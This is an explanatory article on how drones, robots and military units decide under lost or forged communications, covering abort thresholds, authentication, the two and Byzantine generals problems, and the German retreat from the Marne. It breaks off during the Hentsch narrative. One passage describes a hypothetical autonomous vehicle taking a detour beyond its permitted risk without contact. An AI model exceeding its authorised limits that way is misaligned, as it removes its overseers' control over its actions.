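# Command and communication among autonomous units when communications fail

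## What a unit has to decide when contact fails

Robots, drones, crews and military formations must decide what to do when they cannot reach the people who direct them, or cannot be sure that a message comes from those people. Hills, rock and distance block radio signals, headquarters move or come under attack, and an opponent may interfere on purpose. Engineers face this problem when they program what a drone does if it loses its control signal. Armies faced it much earlier, when officers had to act before the next courier arrived.

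A *unit* here is anyone or anything that carries out orders and can act alone for a time: a robot, a drone, a software agent, or a crew or formation with its commander. *Higher command* is the person or headquarters entitled to give the unit orders. When contact fails, the unit has to decide whether to continue its mission, wait or withdraw. If it then receives an order of doubtful origin, it also has to decide whether to obey. These decisions need different evidence, but they are connected because a unit that disregards a doubtful order still has to choose whether to continue, wait or withdraw.

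### How messages fail

*Degraded communications* means any state in which messages go missing, arrive late, change in transit or come from an impostor, up to complete loss of contact. Each kind of failure harms the two decisions in a different way.

| Failure | Continue, wait or withdraw | Obey or disregard |
|---|---|---|
| Loss: the message never arrives | The unit has to infer from silence whether anything has changed | There is nothing to judge, and the unit may be ignoring a recall without knowing it |
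| Delay: the message arrives late | The unit acts on an old picture of the situation | A genuine order may no longer fit, or higher command may since have cancelled it |
| Alteration: the content changes on the way | A wrong report shifts the unit's estimate | The sender is genuine but the instruction is not what the sender wrote |
| Forgery: an impostor writes the message | A false all-clear keeps the unit going, and a false warning turns it back | The unit has to judge the sender as well as the order |

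Accidents can cause messages to be lost, delayed or altered. An opponent can cause all three and can also forge messages. The opponent can do this by *jamming*, which drowns out a radio signal so that nobody can receive it, or by *spoofing*, which is sending a false signal or message that passes for genuine.

Contact can also fail in only one direction. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) counts as a lost link the failure of either the uplink, which carries instructions to the aircraft, or the downlink, which carries the aircraft's status back to the pilot. A pilot who loses only the uplink can still watch the aircraft but cannot steer it, while a pilot who loses only the downlink can still send it orders but cannot see whether they took effect.

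### The threshold for continuing

Every mission rests on premises: the bridge still stands, the second column is on its way, nobody has called the operation off. Let *p* be the chance that the premises still hold. If they do, continuing brings a gain *V*; if they do not, it brings a loss *C*. Withdrawing costs *R* either way, in fuel, time and an unfinished job. The expected result of continuing is *pV* − (1 − *p*)*C*, and the result of withdrawing is −*R*. Continuing is better when

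*p* > (*C* − *R*) / (*V* + *C*).

With *V* = 10, *C* = 30 and *R* = 2, the threshold is 28/40, or 0.7. A unit that thinks its premises 60% likely to hold should therefore turn back, even though they probably do hold, because being wrong costs three times what being right earns. If the way home is dangerous and *R* rises to 20, the threshold drops to 0.25. (These figures, like those in the other worked examples below, are illustrations and describe no real force.)

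The hard part in practice is knowing what to include in *C*. For a single robot in a tunnel, *C* may be the price of the robot, but for a unit in a formation it includes the harm to the other units. *Mission Command* (2019), the US Army's manual on its approach to command, asks subordinates to weigh the benefit of acting on their own against the risk of disrupting the coordination of the whole operation. A cut-off unit will struggle to estimate that risk because it cannot see what the others are doing.

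*R* does not stay constant either. In *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring*, Sun, Hu and Ye (2025) studied when a craft with a possible hidden defect should abort, using a drone as their test case. The uncertainty is about the craft's health rather than its orders, but the choice is similar because the evidence is imperfect, withdrawal takes time, and the craft can also fail on the way home. They proved that after a certain point in the mission, aborting is never worthwhile. Before that point, in the simplest version of their model, aborting is worthwhile only while the estimated chance of a defect is within a range whose upper limit is below 100%. The upper limit probably exists because a craft almost sure to fail may well fail during the return too, so turning back gives up the mission and saves little.

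The lesson for a unit out of contact is that the right decision changes as the mission goes on, even when *p* stays the same. Sun and colleagues also assume that withdrawing leaves the rate of failure unchanged. That assumption is harder to apply to a patrol or a drone, which may be leaving danger behind or going back through it when it turns round.

### Waiting, or moving to regain contact

Waiting makes sense when news could arrive in time to change the decision. With the same figures and *p* at 0.6, continuing is worth −6 and withdrawing −2. If the unit could learn for certain whether its premises hold before choosing, the expected result would be 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2, or 5.2, which is 7.2 better than withdrawing at once. If the chance of regaining contact within the hour is only one in four, waiting an hour is worth a quarter of that, 1.8, and the unit should wait only if the delay does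 less harm than that. Information is worth most when *p* is close to the threshold between withdrawing and continuing. With *p* at 0.95, even certain news would add just 1.4, because the unit would nearly always continue anyway.

The harm from waiting is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens. A hovering drone uses up its battery, and a halted formation gives the enemy time. The Army manual warns that waiting for perfect intelligence may increase risk or forfeit an opportunity. Other units lose almost nothing by waiting. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) lists the rules for Astrobee, a robot that works aboard the International Space Station. When Astrobee loses the signal from the ground, it holds its position, keeps recording video to its own storage, and resumes the live transmission once the signal returns.

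A unit can also go looking for a connection. In *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, Young and Kott (2016) point out that robots can improve their chances of contact by moving to suitable places, and that those which seldom meet should tell each other where and when they are likely to make contact again. An agreed time and place also helps units detect trouble, because a missed appointment is much stronger evidence of it than ordinary silence. Young and Kott also note that failed attempts to transmit waste energy and give the enemy clues, so a unit in hostile territory may do better to move before trying to transmit.

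The simplest way to regain contact is to go back to where the radio last worked. The robots in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) retraced their path after a set number of failed pings (short test messages), unless the supervisor had given them a set time to explore out of range. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett, in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagines a jammed reconnaissance drone that finishes its search, then flies back towards where it lost the link so that it can report. Regaining contact is part of that drone's mission, because the coordinates it collects are useless unless they reach the artillery.

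### Silence as evidence

Suppose that headquarters sends a message every hour, that 30% of messages go missing, each independently of the rest, and that the unit starts out 95% sure that headquarters is still sending. Three messages in a row fail to arrive. If headquarters is still sending, the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If it has stopped, silence is certain. The chance that headquarters is still sending is now

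(0.95 × 0.027) / (0.95 × 0.027 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.34.

One missed message lowers the figure from 95% to 85%, a second to 63% and a third to 34%. A fourth would lower it to 13%.

This differs from *p*, the probability that the mission's premises still hold, because headquarters may have stopped sending only because its generator broke down, in which case the mission may be as sound as before. Say the premises hold with probability 0.9 if headquarters is still sending and 0.4 if it has stopped. Then *p* is about 0.72 after two missed messages and 0.57 after three, so with a threshold of 0.7 the unit turns back after the third. If higher command had announced a period of radio silence beforehand, the same three hours without a message would not lower *p*.

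The calculation's weak point is its assumption that messages are lost independently. A ridge or a jammer that blocks one message will probably block the next. In the extreme case, where a single cause blocks either all three messages or none, three silences are no stronger evidence than one, and the figure stays at 85%.

A computer on a network cannot tell from silence alone whether another computer has crashed or is merely slow. Programs called failure detectors estimate which is true, mostly from "heartbeats", short messages that each machine sends at regular intervals. In *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026) compared 13 of these detectors on machines in Sweden, Poland and Belgium (◇P is the label for detectors that may err at first but eventually stop erring). In one recording, heartbeats were due every 10 milliseconds, and 99.9% of the gaps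 between them were shorter than about 67 milliseconds. One gap lasted 219.7 seconds, long enough for some 22,000 heartbeats, although the sender was still running. Anyone who treated the missing heartbeats as independent losses and multiplied their probabilities would have concluded within the first second that the sender had crashed.

In the same measurements, detectors were far more accurate when they had more time. With ten heartbeats a second and at most a tenth of a second to detect a crash, the best detector was wrong 16% of the time. With half a second allowed, the best was wrong 0.04% of the time, and the lowest rate of false alarms fell more than a thousandfold. The machines were healthy and the network was working and unjammed, so these figures do not transfer to a battlefield, though the tradeoff between speed and accuracy surely does. Some of the detectors output a rising level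 of suspicion instead of a verdict, and each application chooses the level at which it acts. This separates assessing the evidence from weighing the stakes, much as *p* is separate from the threshold.

The silence may also be due to a fault in the unit that is listening. *Lifeguard* (2017), a design for computers that monitor one another, makes a machine wait longer before declaring another dead if it is not receiving and processing messages promptly itself. The wait shortens when other machines independently report the same suspicion, and the first such report shortens it most. A unit with a damaged antenna is in the same position as the slow machine, and it learns more from a neighbour who has also heard nothing from headquarters than from another hour of listening alone.

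### Settling the answer in advance

Few units do this arithmetic on the spot. Higher command, or the designer, does a rougher version beforehand and hands over the result.

For machines the usual form is *lost-link behaviour*, the response programmed for when the control link fails, such as hovering, landing, returning or continuing. Under the FAA notice, an unmanned aircraft's procedure should include at least a route, points at which to circle, altitudes, communication arrangements, and places to end the flight deliberately if recovery is not feasible. (The FAA cancelled the notice in April 2017 because it had incorporated the text into its standing order for air traffic control.) Such a procedure makes the aircraft predictable to controllers, who have to keep other traffic out of its way. However, somebody chooses the response before take-off, and the aircraft will carry it out whether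 or not it suits the circumstances.

People usually get more latitude. *Delegated authority* is permission given in advance to take certain decisions without asking. *Commander's intent* is a short statement of an operation's purpose, key tasks and desired end state, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. If a unit is ordered to hold a bridge and the bridge collapses, it can no longer follow the order, but it can still act on the intent to keep the enemy from crossing before dark. A subordinate may know what the commander would want and still lack the authority to do it, because commanders reserve some decisions for themselves.

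Under the Army manual, a subordinate who has time should first try to report the new situation and recommend a course of action. A subordinate who cannot reach the commander must depart from orders that no longer fit, provided that the departure serves the commander's intent. Because the departure is required, doing nothing could be a failure of duty. The manual's example is the airborne assault on Sicily in July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots scattered some 3,400 paratroopers far from their drop zones and small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found nearby. The manual credits the operation's success largely to these groups. The Army took the story from a popular article of 2016 and chose it to recommend the method, so it is better read as an illustration of what the Army wants than as proof that the method works.

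Machines that act on intent in this way are still mostly proposals. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes an imaginary ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier into a zone without radio contact, weighs its options against the commander's intent and takes a detour that exceeds its permitted risk. The commander approves the detour afterwards, but the example would be more instructive if the commander had rejected it. Corbett proposes that drones fall back on key tasks loaded before launch, but concedes that no single military drone yet combines the abilities this requires.

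### Orders of doubtful origin

*Authentication* is checking that a message comes from the sender it claims and that nobody has altered it. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers the sender check under *Source authentication* and the alteration check in another definition. *Freshness* is a separate property, meaning that the message is current and not an old one sent again. An opponent can record a genuine withdrawal order on Monday and retransmit it on Thursday with every mark of authenticity intact. The NIST glossary calls this a *replay attack*.

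*Authentication Protocols*, a textbook section, gives two ways to detect replayed messages. The sender can include the time, under the same protection as the rest of the message, but the check is only as accurate as the match between the two sides' clocks. Or the sender can include a nonce, a random number used only once, so that the receiver can reject a number it has seen before. The first method can fail after a long loss of contact because the clocks can drift apart. If a unit accepts only orders less than a minute old and its clock has drifted by two minutes, it may refuse every genuine order it gets.

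No check is perfect, so the unit is again dealing in probabilities. Suppose that half of all such messages are forgeries, and that a check passes 99% of genuine messages and 5% of forged ones. A message that passes is genuine with probability

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95.

The probability that a message passing the check is genuine depends heavily on the share of messages that are forged. If nine in ten are forged, a message that passes the same check is only 69% likely to be genuine. A unit that has just lost contact under suspicious circumstances should therefore trust the same codeword less than it did before.

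A unit that receives an order may obey a forgery or refuse a genuine order. If the first error would do harm *F* and the second harm *D*, the unit should obey when the probability that the order is genuine exceeds *F* / (*F* + *D*). If the harms are equal, the threshold is one half. If obeying a forgery would do fifty times the harm, the threshold is about 98%, and the unit should not obey a message that is 95% likely to be genuine. The threshold therefore depends on what the order says, since obeying a forged order to return to base wastes a mission, while obeying a forged order to fire may kill people whom nobody meant to attack.

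Reducing one error tends to raise the other because genuine and forged messages can look alike to the unit. Real orders may arrive garbled, late or with a mistake in the code, while good forgeries have no such defects. A unit that tolerates small defects will obey more forgeries, but one that tolerates none will refuse real orders from a headquarters in difficulty, when orders are likely to be urgent. Requiring messages to pass a second, independent check of the same quality as well as the first would cut the share of forgeries obeyed from 5% to 0.25% and raise the share of genuine orders refused from 1% to about 2%. This is worthwhile in most circumstances, but only if the checks are independent. An opponent who has captured the code book may pass both. Calling back on another channel, if the unit still has one, can reduce both errors.

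## Generals who can communicate only by messenger

A unit that calls back to confirm an order can remain in doubt, because the confirmation may also be lost. Computer scientists study this difficulty through a story about two generals. It was the first problem in computer communication to be proved unsolvable. E. A. Akkoyunlu, K. Ekanadham and R. V. Huber published it in 1975, with two groups of gangsters instead of armies. The computer scientist Jim Gray gave it its military name in 1978.

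In Halpern and Moses's version (1990), from *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, two divisions camp on two hilltops with the enemy in the valley below. They win if both attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack without being sure the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour to cross and may get lost or captured. The messenger gets through every time that night, but the generals still never manage to arrange an attack.

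General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and General B receives it an hour later. A will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, because B would stay put if it had not. So B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A is satisfied, but B does not know that it arrived, and A will attack only if it did. A can acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A does not know whether B received that.

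### Why no number of confirmations is enough

The story shows only that one way of arranging the attack fails. Halpern and Moses rule out every way by induction on the number of messages delivered. They show that zero messages are not enough, and that if some number is not enough, one more is not enough either.

If no messages are delivered, B has heard of no attack and stays put. Now assume that *k* messages are never enough, and suppose a scheme works with *k* + 1. Whoever sends the last message gets no reply to it, and so attacks whether or not it arrives. The scheme guarantees that neither general attacks alone, so the receiver must also attack whether or not it arrives. The generals could therefore leave out the last message and attack after *k* messages, which contradicts the assumption.

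This argument relies only on the rule that neither general ever attacks unless the other does. It does not require the attacks to be simultaneous, so allowing the divisions to attack an hour apart would not solve the problem.

The generals could keep that rule by never attacking. Almeida's (2007) lecture slides, *Distributed Consensus with Link Failures*, exclude this by requiring an attack when both generals are ready and every message arrives. The proof starts from that case and deletes the messages one at a time, beginning with the last. The sender of a deleted message does not know it was lost and attacks as before, so the receiver must attack too. Once every message has been deleted, both generals attack without having communicated. Neither can tell whether the other is ready, so the proof can make first one and then the other unready, and both still attack although neither wants to.

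### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of what the generals know about each other. A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message that gets through adds at most one level of this knowledge. After the first message, B knows that A wants to attack, and after the acknowledgement, A knows that B knows. No finite number of messages can therefore produce common knowledge.

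The two proved that under any correct scheme, when the generals attack, the attack is common knowledge between them. They also proved, as *Common knowledge revisited* summarises it, that where messages may fail, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have done so without messages. Together, these results rule out the attack.

The difference between everyone knowing a fact and its being common knowledge is easy to underrate. Halpern and Moses illustrate it with a puzzle in which two children, Alice and Bob, have muddy foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both answer no. He asks again, and both answer yes. Alice has reasoned that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, concluded that he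 was the muddy one and answered yes the first time. She could not have reasoned this way before the announcement, because she did not know that Bob knew there was any mud. If the father had instead told each child privately, the information would not have helped them.

For military units, the equivalent of the announcement is a briefing that all the commanders attend together. A plan made there is common knowledge before any messenger sets out, and it remains so even if later messages are lost. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the generals' problem assumes they have no initial plan. Two generals who had agreed over dinner to attack at dawn on Thursday could do so. Once apart, however, they could not change the plan and be certain that both had adopted the change.

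### The electronic mail game

The generals in the story insist on certainty, but a real commander would usually settle for a good chance, in line with the threshold for continuing or withdrawing. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) presents a case in which even ten confirmations are not nearly as good as common knowledge.

Two players each choose whether to attack or stay. The enemy is either strong or weak, and a joint attack benefits them only if the enemy is weak. The actions in Rubinstein's model are abstract, so the military labels and the numbers here are illustrative. His result requires the loss from attacking alone to be larger than the gain from a successful joint attack.

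| | Enemy strong | Enemy weak |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 10 each | 0 each |
| Both attack | 0 each | 10 each |
| One attacks alone | −30 for the attacker, 0 for the other | −30 for the attacker, 0 for the other |

Suppose the enemy is strong 60% of the time and weak otherwise, and only player 1 can see which. If the enemy is weak, player 1's computer automatically emails player 2's computer, which sends back a confirmation. The computers keep confirming each other's emails until one is lost, and each email has a 1% chance of being lost. Each player then sees how many emails their own computer sent and decides whether to attack.

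Player 1 stays if the enemy is strong. If no message arrives, Player 2 can be over 99% sure that the enemy is strong, so Player 2 stays too.

Next take player 1 after sending one email and getting no answer. Either the email was lost, which has a chance of 1%, or it arrived and the reply was lost, which has a chance of 0.99 × 1%, or 0.99%. So the probability that the email was lost is 1/1.99, or about 50.25%. In that case player 2 has received nothing and is staying. Attacking is therefore worth at most

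0.4975 × 10 − 0.5025 × 30 ≈ −10.1,

while staying is worth 0. Player 1 stays, even though the enemy is weak.

Player 2, who has received one email but no answer to its reply, is in the same position. The reply is slightly more likely to have been lost than the answer to it, and if the reply was lost, player 1 is staying for the reason just given. So player 2 stays too. The same calculation applies after any number of confirmations, because the exchange always ends with an unanswered email, which is slightly more likely to have been lost than its answer. If the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, both players could attack and collect 10 each.

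The automatic replies keep the players from coordinating. If the computers send one email and no confirmations, player 1 is 99% confident that player 2 has the news, and attacking is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 30, or 9.6. Player 2 attacks on receiving the email and stays otherwise, and neither has a reason to do anything else. The players do better without confirmations because player 1 never has to interpret a missing reply.

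*Faulty Communication*, a later study of the game, found that the result still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and that it extends to more than two players who meet in public but never all together. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) found that the two players can attack together if a mediator informs both in the same way, as a headquarters does when it sends its order directly to both units. The messages must fail rarely enough, with a limit that depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs above, and a mediator whose two messages fail independently with probability *q*, a player who has received the news should attack if 10(1 − *q*) exceeds 30*q*, that is, if *q* is below 25%.

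Real players would probably attack after a thousand confirmations, and economists often cite the game as a case in which people would not follow the induction to its end. If player 2 attacks once three emails have arrived, player 1 does best to attack once their own computer has sent four, and player 2 then does best to wait for a fourth email. Each further round of this reasoning raises the requirement by one email, so players who stop after two or three rounds would still attack after a handful of confirmations.

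Experiments could settle the matter only if they copied the game closely. *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission and communication cost* examines a version in which communication is strategic and costs something. Rubinstein's emails are automatic and free, so the study can test his prediction only indirectly. His result seems a poor forecast of what two experienced commanders would do. It is more useful as a warning to people who write rules for machines, because software can follow an induction for as many steps as its rules require.

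### Accepting a small risk

Engineers deal with the two generals problem by accepting a small risk that only one general attacks. For example, General A sends four messengers and attacks whatever happens, and General B attacks if at least one arrives. If each messenger has a 0.3 probability of going missing, independently of the others, the probability that all four fail is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. With twelve messengers, it falls below one in a million. These figures do not hold if a single cause, such as a patrol on the only road, can stop every messenger.

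A confirmation shifts this risk from A to B without removing it. If A waits for an acknowledgement before attacking, and B sends four messengers in reply and attacks whether or not they arrive, A can no longer attack alone. But B will attack alone if all four replies fail, which again has a probability of about 0.8%. One general always has to act on an unconfirmed message, but the two can decide beforehand which one. The sensible choice is the general whose division could better survive attacking alone.

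The generals can also agree on a default and a deadline, such as staying on the hill if no order has come by midnight. Because they agree on this face to face, it is common knowledge, and both will do the same thing if communication fails completely. A good default does little harm if the silence was accidental. The deadline ends the waiting, but the impossibility proof still applies. If A's order to attack is due to arrive shortly before midnight, A still has to decide what to do without knowing whether it arrived.

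Almeida describes another approach, in which the generals state their assumption about losses explicitly. They might judge that in 99% of cases no more than three messengers in a row will fail. A fixed procedure that sends four, one after another, is then certain to work in those cases, and the generals know it does not provide for the remaining 1%. This approach suits planners who have records of how a link behaves but no reason to think its failures are independent.

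### An enemy who chooses which messengers to stop

The 0.8% figure assumes that messengers go missing by chance. George Varghese and Nancy Lynch worked out how well generals can do when an opponent decides which messages get through and the generals can make random choices the opponent cannot see. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) restates the method and improves the proof of its limits.

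The generals fix a number of rounds, *R*, and in each round both send everything they know. At the start, A secretly draws a number between 1 and *R*, called the key, and includes it in every message. Each general also keeps a count, called the information level, which starts at 0. A general who learns that the other has reached some level moves to one level above it. After *R* rounds, a general attacks if both were ready at the start and that general's level is at least as high as the key. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that the level measures exactly how many layers deep a general's knowledge of the other's knowledge goes.

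The levels of the two generals never differ by more than one. If *R* = 10 and the enemy lets all messages through for four rounds, then one more from A to B, and then none, B ends at level 5 and A at level 4. Both attack if the key is 4 or less, and neither attacks if it is 6 or more. B attacks alone only if the key is exactly 5, which has a one in ten chance. The enemy may cut communications at any other point, but without knowing the key it cannot raise the chance of one general attacking alone above one in ten.

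Varghese and Lynch showed that no method can get the probability of a split below 1/(*R* + 1). Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raised that bound to 1/*R*, so the method above is the best possible. A general who hears nothing must stay put, since the other may not be ready, but if both are ready and every message arrives, both must attack. A series of cases connects these two extremes, and only one general can notice the difference between each case and the next. The probability of attacking has to rise from 0 to 1 along the series, and the permitted risk of a split limits how much it can rise at each step.

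Reducing the risk to 1% therefore takes 100 rounds, or more than four days if each crossing takes an hour. If messengers are lost independently, four sent together can achieve the same risk in a single crossing.

Almeida argues that the model fits neither ordinary message loss nor a determined enemy. It requires the method to work even when no message ever gets through, which is too pessimistic an assumption for ordinary losses. It also makes too little allowance for a determined enemy, who may be able to read the messages. An enemy who learned that the key was 5 could cut communications in the fifth round, as above, and split the generals every time. The messages therefore need encryption or some other protection to keep the key secret.

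### Traitors

Both generals have been honest up to this point. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), every message arrives, but some of the generals are traitors and may tell different people different things. Lamport later wrote that he took the generals from the older problem because he had noticed that problems told as stories got more attention. A traitor represents a computer that sends conflicting information to different parts of a system. A unit under enemy control could do the same.

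A commander sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants should obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it should be the one the commander sent. The lieutenants can tell each other what order they received, but this does not help when there are three generals, including the commander, and one of them is a traitor.

Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives an order to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports having received an order to retreat. If the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is lying, Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal commander ordered it. But the commander may be the traitor, having told Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, and so must attack in both. By the same argument, Lieutenant 2 must obey the order to retreat. So when the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the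 other retreats.

The general rule follows from this small case. Suppose a method let 3*m* generals cope with *m* traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of *m* generals. If one of the three were a traitor, *m* of the 3*m* parts would be traitors, which the method could handle, so the three generals would have solved a problem that has no solution. Tolerating *m* traitors therefore takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals, or four for one traitor and seven for two. Lamport and his colleagues proved that the same number is necessary even if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

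Four generals can reach agreement among the loyal ones even if one is a traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard, and all of them follow the majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard, so they have the same three reports and reach the same decision. They retreat if there is no majority or no order.

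The number of messages grows quickly with the number of traitors, because the lieutenants must report on one another's reports. With seven generals and two traitors, the last round alone takes 120 messages, and with ten generals and three traitors, it takes 3,024.

### How signatures remove the limit

Lieutenant 1 was stuck because Lieutenant 2 could misreport the commander's order. In their second method, Lamport and colleagues assume that each general signs his messages, that nobody can forge a signature or alter a signed message without detection, and that everyone can check the signatures.

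Signed orders allow three generals to cope with one traitor. The commander signs an order and sends it to both lieutenants, who show each other what they received. If the commander orders an attack and Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 cannot forge a signed order to retreat, so Lieutenant 1 sees only the valid order to attack and obeys it. If the commander is the traitor and signs two different orders, both lieutenants see both. They know the commander is a traitor because nobody else could have signed the orders, and they both follow a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating when orders conflict.

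Two or more traitors could hold back a second signed order and show it to one loyal lieutenant too late for that lieutenant to pass it on. To prevent this, everyone who forwards an order adds a signature. If there are at most *m* traitors, an order arriving in the last round must carry the signatures of the commander and *m* different lieutenants. If the commander is a traitor, at most *m* − 1 lieutenants are traitors too, so at least one of the lieutenants who signed is loyal. That lieutenant sent the order to the others on first seeing it, so every loyal lieutenant already has it. The method works for any number of traitors, though the problem is meaningful only when there are at least two loyal generals.

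### Which assumptions hold for real units

Both methods assume that every message between loyal generals arrives, which is not true of radio links in hilly or contested country. Without signatures, generals cannot distinguish a broken link from a faulty general, so a broken link counts toward the *m* faults the method can tolerate. With signatures, it only closes one route. Lamport and colleagues proved that the signed method, with enough rounds of forwarding, still works as long as the loyal generals can reach one another through other loyal generals. The method does not help a unit that nobody can reach.

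The unsigned method also assumes that the receiver knows who sent each message. This assumption is reasonable for computers joined by fixed wires, but much less so for radios on a shared frequency, where anyone with a transmitter can pose as another sender. Links with signatures don't need it.

The assumption that a general can tell when a message was never sent is harder to satisfy, because it requires a maximum delivery time and clocks that agree to within a known error. If a messenger takes at most 60 minutes and the clocks differ by at most 5, a lieutenant has to allow 65 minutes for a direct order and 130 for one that comes through another lieutenant. After that, the lieutenant can treat a missing order as never sent. Jamming removes the maximum delivery time, so the method may treat a loyal unit with a blocked radio as a traitor. According to the paper, keeping the clocks synchronized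 when some units are faulty is no easier than solving the original problem.

Cryptography can make forged signatures extremely unlikely, but only while the keys stay secret. An enemy who captures a drone and extracts its key can sign as that drone, which then counts as a traitor. The proofs cover a given number of traitors, which someone has to choose in advance. If the units all run the same software, their risks are not separate, because one flaw could make them all traitors at once. The paper's remedy for replayed orders is to put a sequence number on each one.

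Even when every assumption holds, a loyal commander may misread the situation and give a bad order, which the lieutenants will all agree on and carry out. The methods also give no protection when the link between two generals fails completely. A signed order to attack may reach one division and not the other, and its sender can be no more certain whether it arrived than General A was with a single messenger.

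## A staff officer and the German retreat from the Marne in 1914

In September 1914 German supreme headquarters had to coordinate its armies through a messenger, Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch. He was a 44-year-old staff officer who ran the intelligence section. Unlike the messengers in the story of the two generals, he had, or believed he had, the authority to give orders himself. On 9 September he ordered the German First Army to break off its attack near Paris and retreat, and the army obeyed.

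The Germans had planned to defeat France quickly by swinging three armies through Belgium and round the French flank. By early September the outermost of them, Alexander von Kluck's First Army, was about 30 kilometres from Paris, with Karl von Bülow's Second Army on its left. On 5 September one of Kluck's corps ran into a new French army coming from the direction of Paris. Kluck turned west to fight it on the river Ourcq and pulled one corps after another away from Bülow. This opened a gap of about 50 kilometres between the two German armies, covered by little more than cavalry, and British and French troops began to move into it.

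Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, never wrote down Hentsch's instructions, and nobody took minutes at the decisive meetings. The only document from the time is Hentsch's report of 15 September. *The Marne, 1914* (Herwig, 2020; first published in 2009) reconstructs the rest from extracts of officers' diaries that became accessible after East Germany collapsed. Many of the other accounts date from after the war, when their writers had reputations to defend.

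### Why Luxembourg knew so little

Helmuth von Moltke directed the campaign from Luxembourg, more than 150 miles from First Army. According to *The Hentsch Inquiry* (Edmonds, 2024), a reprint of a 1922 article by a retired British general, Moltke could reach his armies only by wireless and by officers in motor cars, and a wireless message took eight or even twelve hours. This slightly overstates the difficulty, since Fourth and Fifth Armies had telephone links to Luxembourg, but First Army had no direct line.

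The equipment was part of the trouble. *Communications Telephone*, an article on a specialist website, explains that the German army used two types of radio that could not communicate with each other. Each army on the right flank therefore carried one of each, but supreme headquarters had only one station, so messages from several armies probably had to queue for it.

German commanders' reporting habits made matters worse. Sonnenberger (2014), in *Mission Command During the War of Movement in World War I*, found that German doctrine excused commanders from reporting during a battle, and that they saw little need to tell supreme headquarters or their neighbours what they intended. Bülow had four trains of telephone troops at Dormans who were studying handbooks on how to lay lines, but nobody told them to lay one to Kluck, who was less than 60 kilometres away.

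The historian Robert Citino, whom Sonnenberger quotes, takes nearly the opposite view, that Moltke had too much information and no time to read the paper piled on his desk. Both descriptions may be right. Either way, by the morning of 8 September Moltke had heard nothing from First or Second Army for two days. He could infer very little from their silence, because an army would have been silent whether it was winning, losing or merely following regulations.

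### What Moltke told Hentsch

Moltke thought that neither he nor his chief of operations, Gerhard Tappen, could leave Luxembourg. A colonel volunteered to go, but Moltke preferred Hentsch, who had visited both armies three days earlier. Moltke and Hentsch had a last talk alone at about nine in the morning. There are three versions of what authority Hentsch had when he left.

- Hentsch wrote that Moltke had given him full powers to order the whole army back to a named line, from Sainte-Menehould through Reims to Soissons, if this proved necessary.
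- The official inquiry of 1917 found that he was to bring back a clear picture of the situation. If the right wing had already begun to retreat, he was to direct the movement so that the gap closed, and could give binding orders for that purpose.
- Tappen later wrote that the discussion before the mission had stressed holding out and avoiding any withdrawal.

Tappen's version is compatible with the inquiry's, because an officer can hope for no retreat and still have orders for steering one. Hentsch's version differs on an important point, since "if necessary" let him judge whether a retreat was needed, whereas "if already begun" required one to have started. Herwig thinks Moltke most likely used the wider wording, and notes that Hentsch described his powers this way to a captain in the car, before he had anything to excuse. The website article *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4* calls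 the directive ambiguous and considers the question open.

Sending an officer with spoken instructions was normal. Edmonds notes that in the war of 1870–71, staff officers from headquarters explained orders and, if necessary, gave them in the chief's name. Moltke had also already sent four emissaries to Sixth Army in Lorraine, but they had no authority to direct operations, and the Kaiser had warned one of them not to let his suggestions sound like orders. The custom explains why nobody found Hentsch's arrival odd, but it does not establish how much authority he had to give orders.

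Hentsch told the captain he wished that his orders were in writing and that Moltke had either gone in person or sent someone more senior. He feared that he would become the scapegoat.

### The evening at Second Army

Hentsch left Luxembourg at ten on 8 September with two captains. He could have driven straight to Second and First Armies, but decided to visit Fifth, Fourth and Third on the way, which took most of the day. All three sounded hopeful. He telephoned Luxembourg from Fourth Army to say there was no urgency, and radioed from Third Army that its position was entirely favourable, although the French had stopped its attack.

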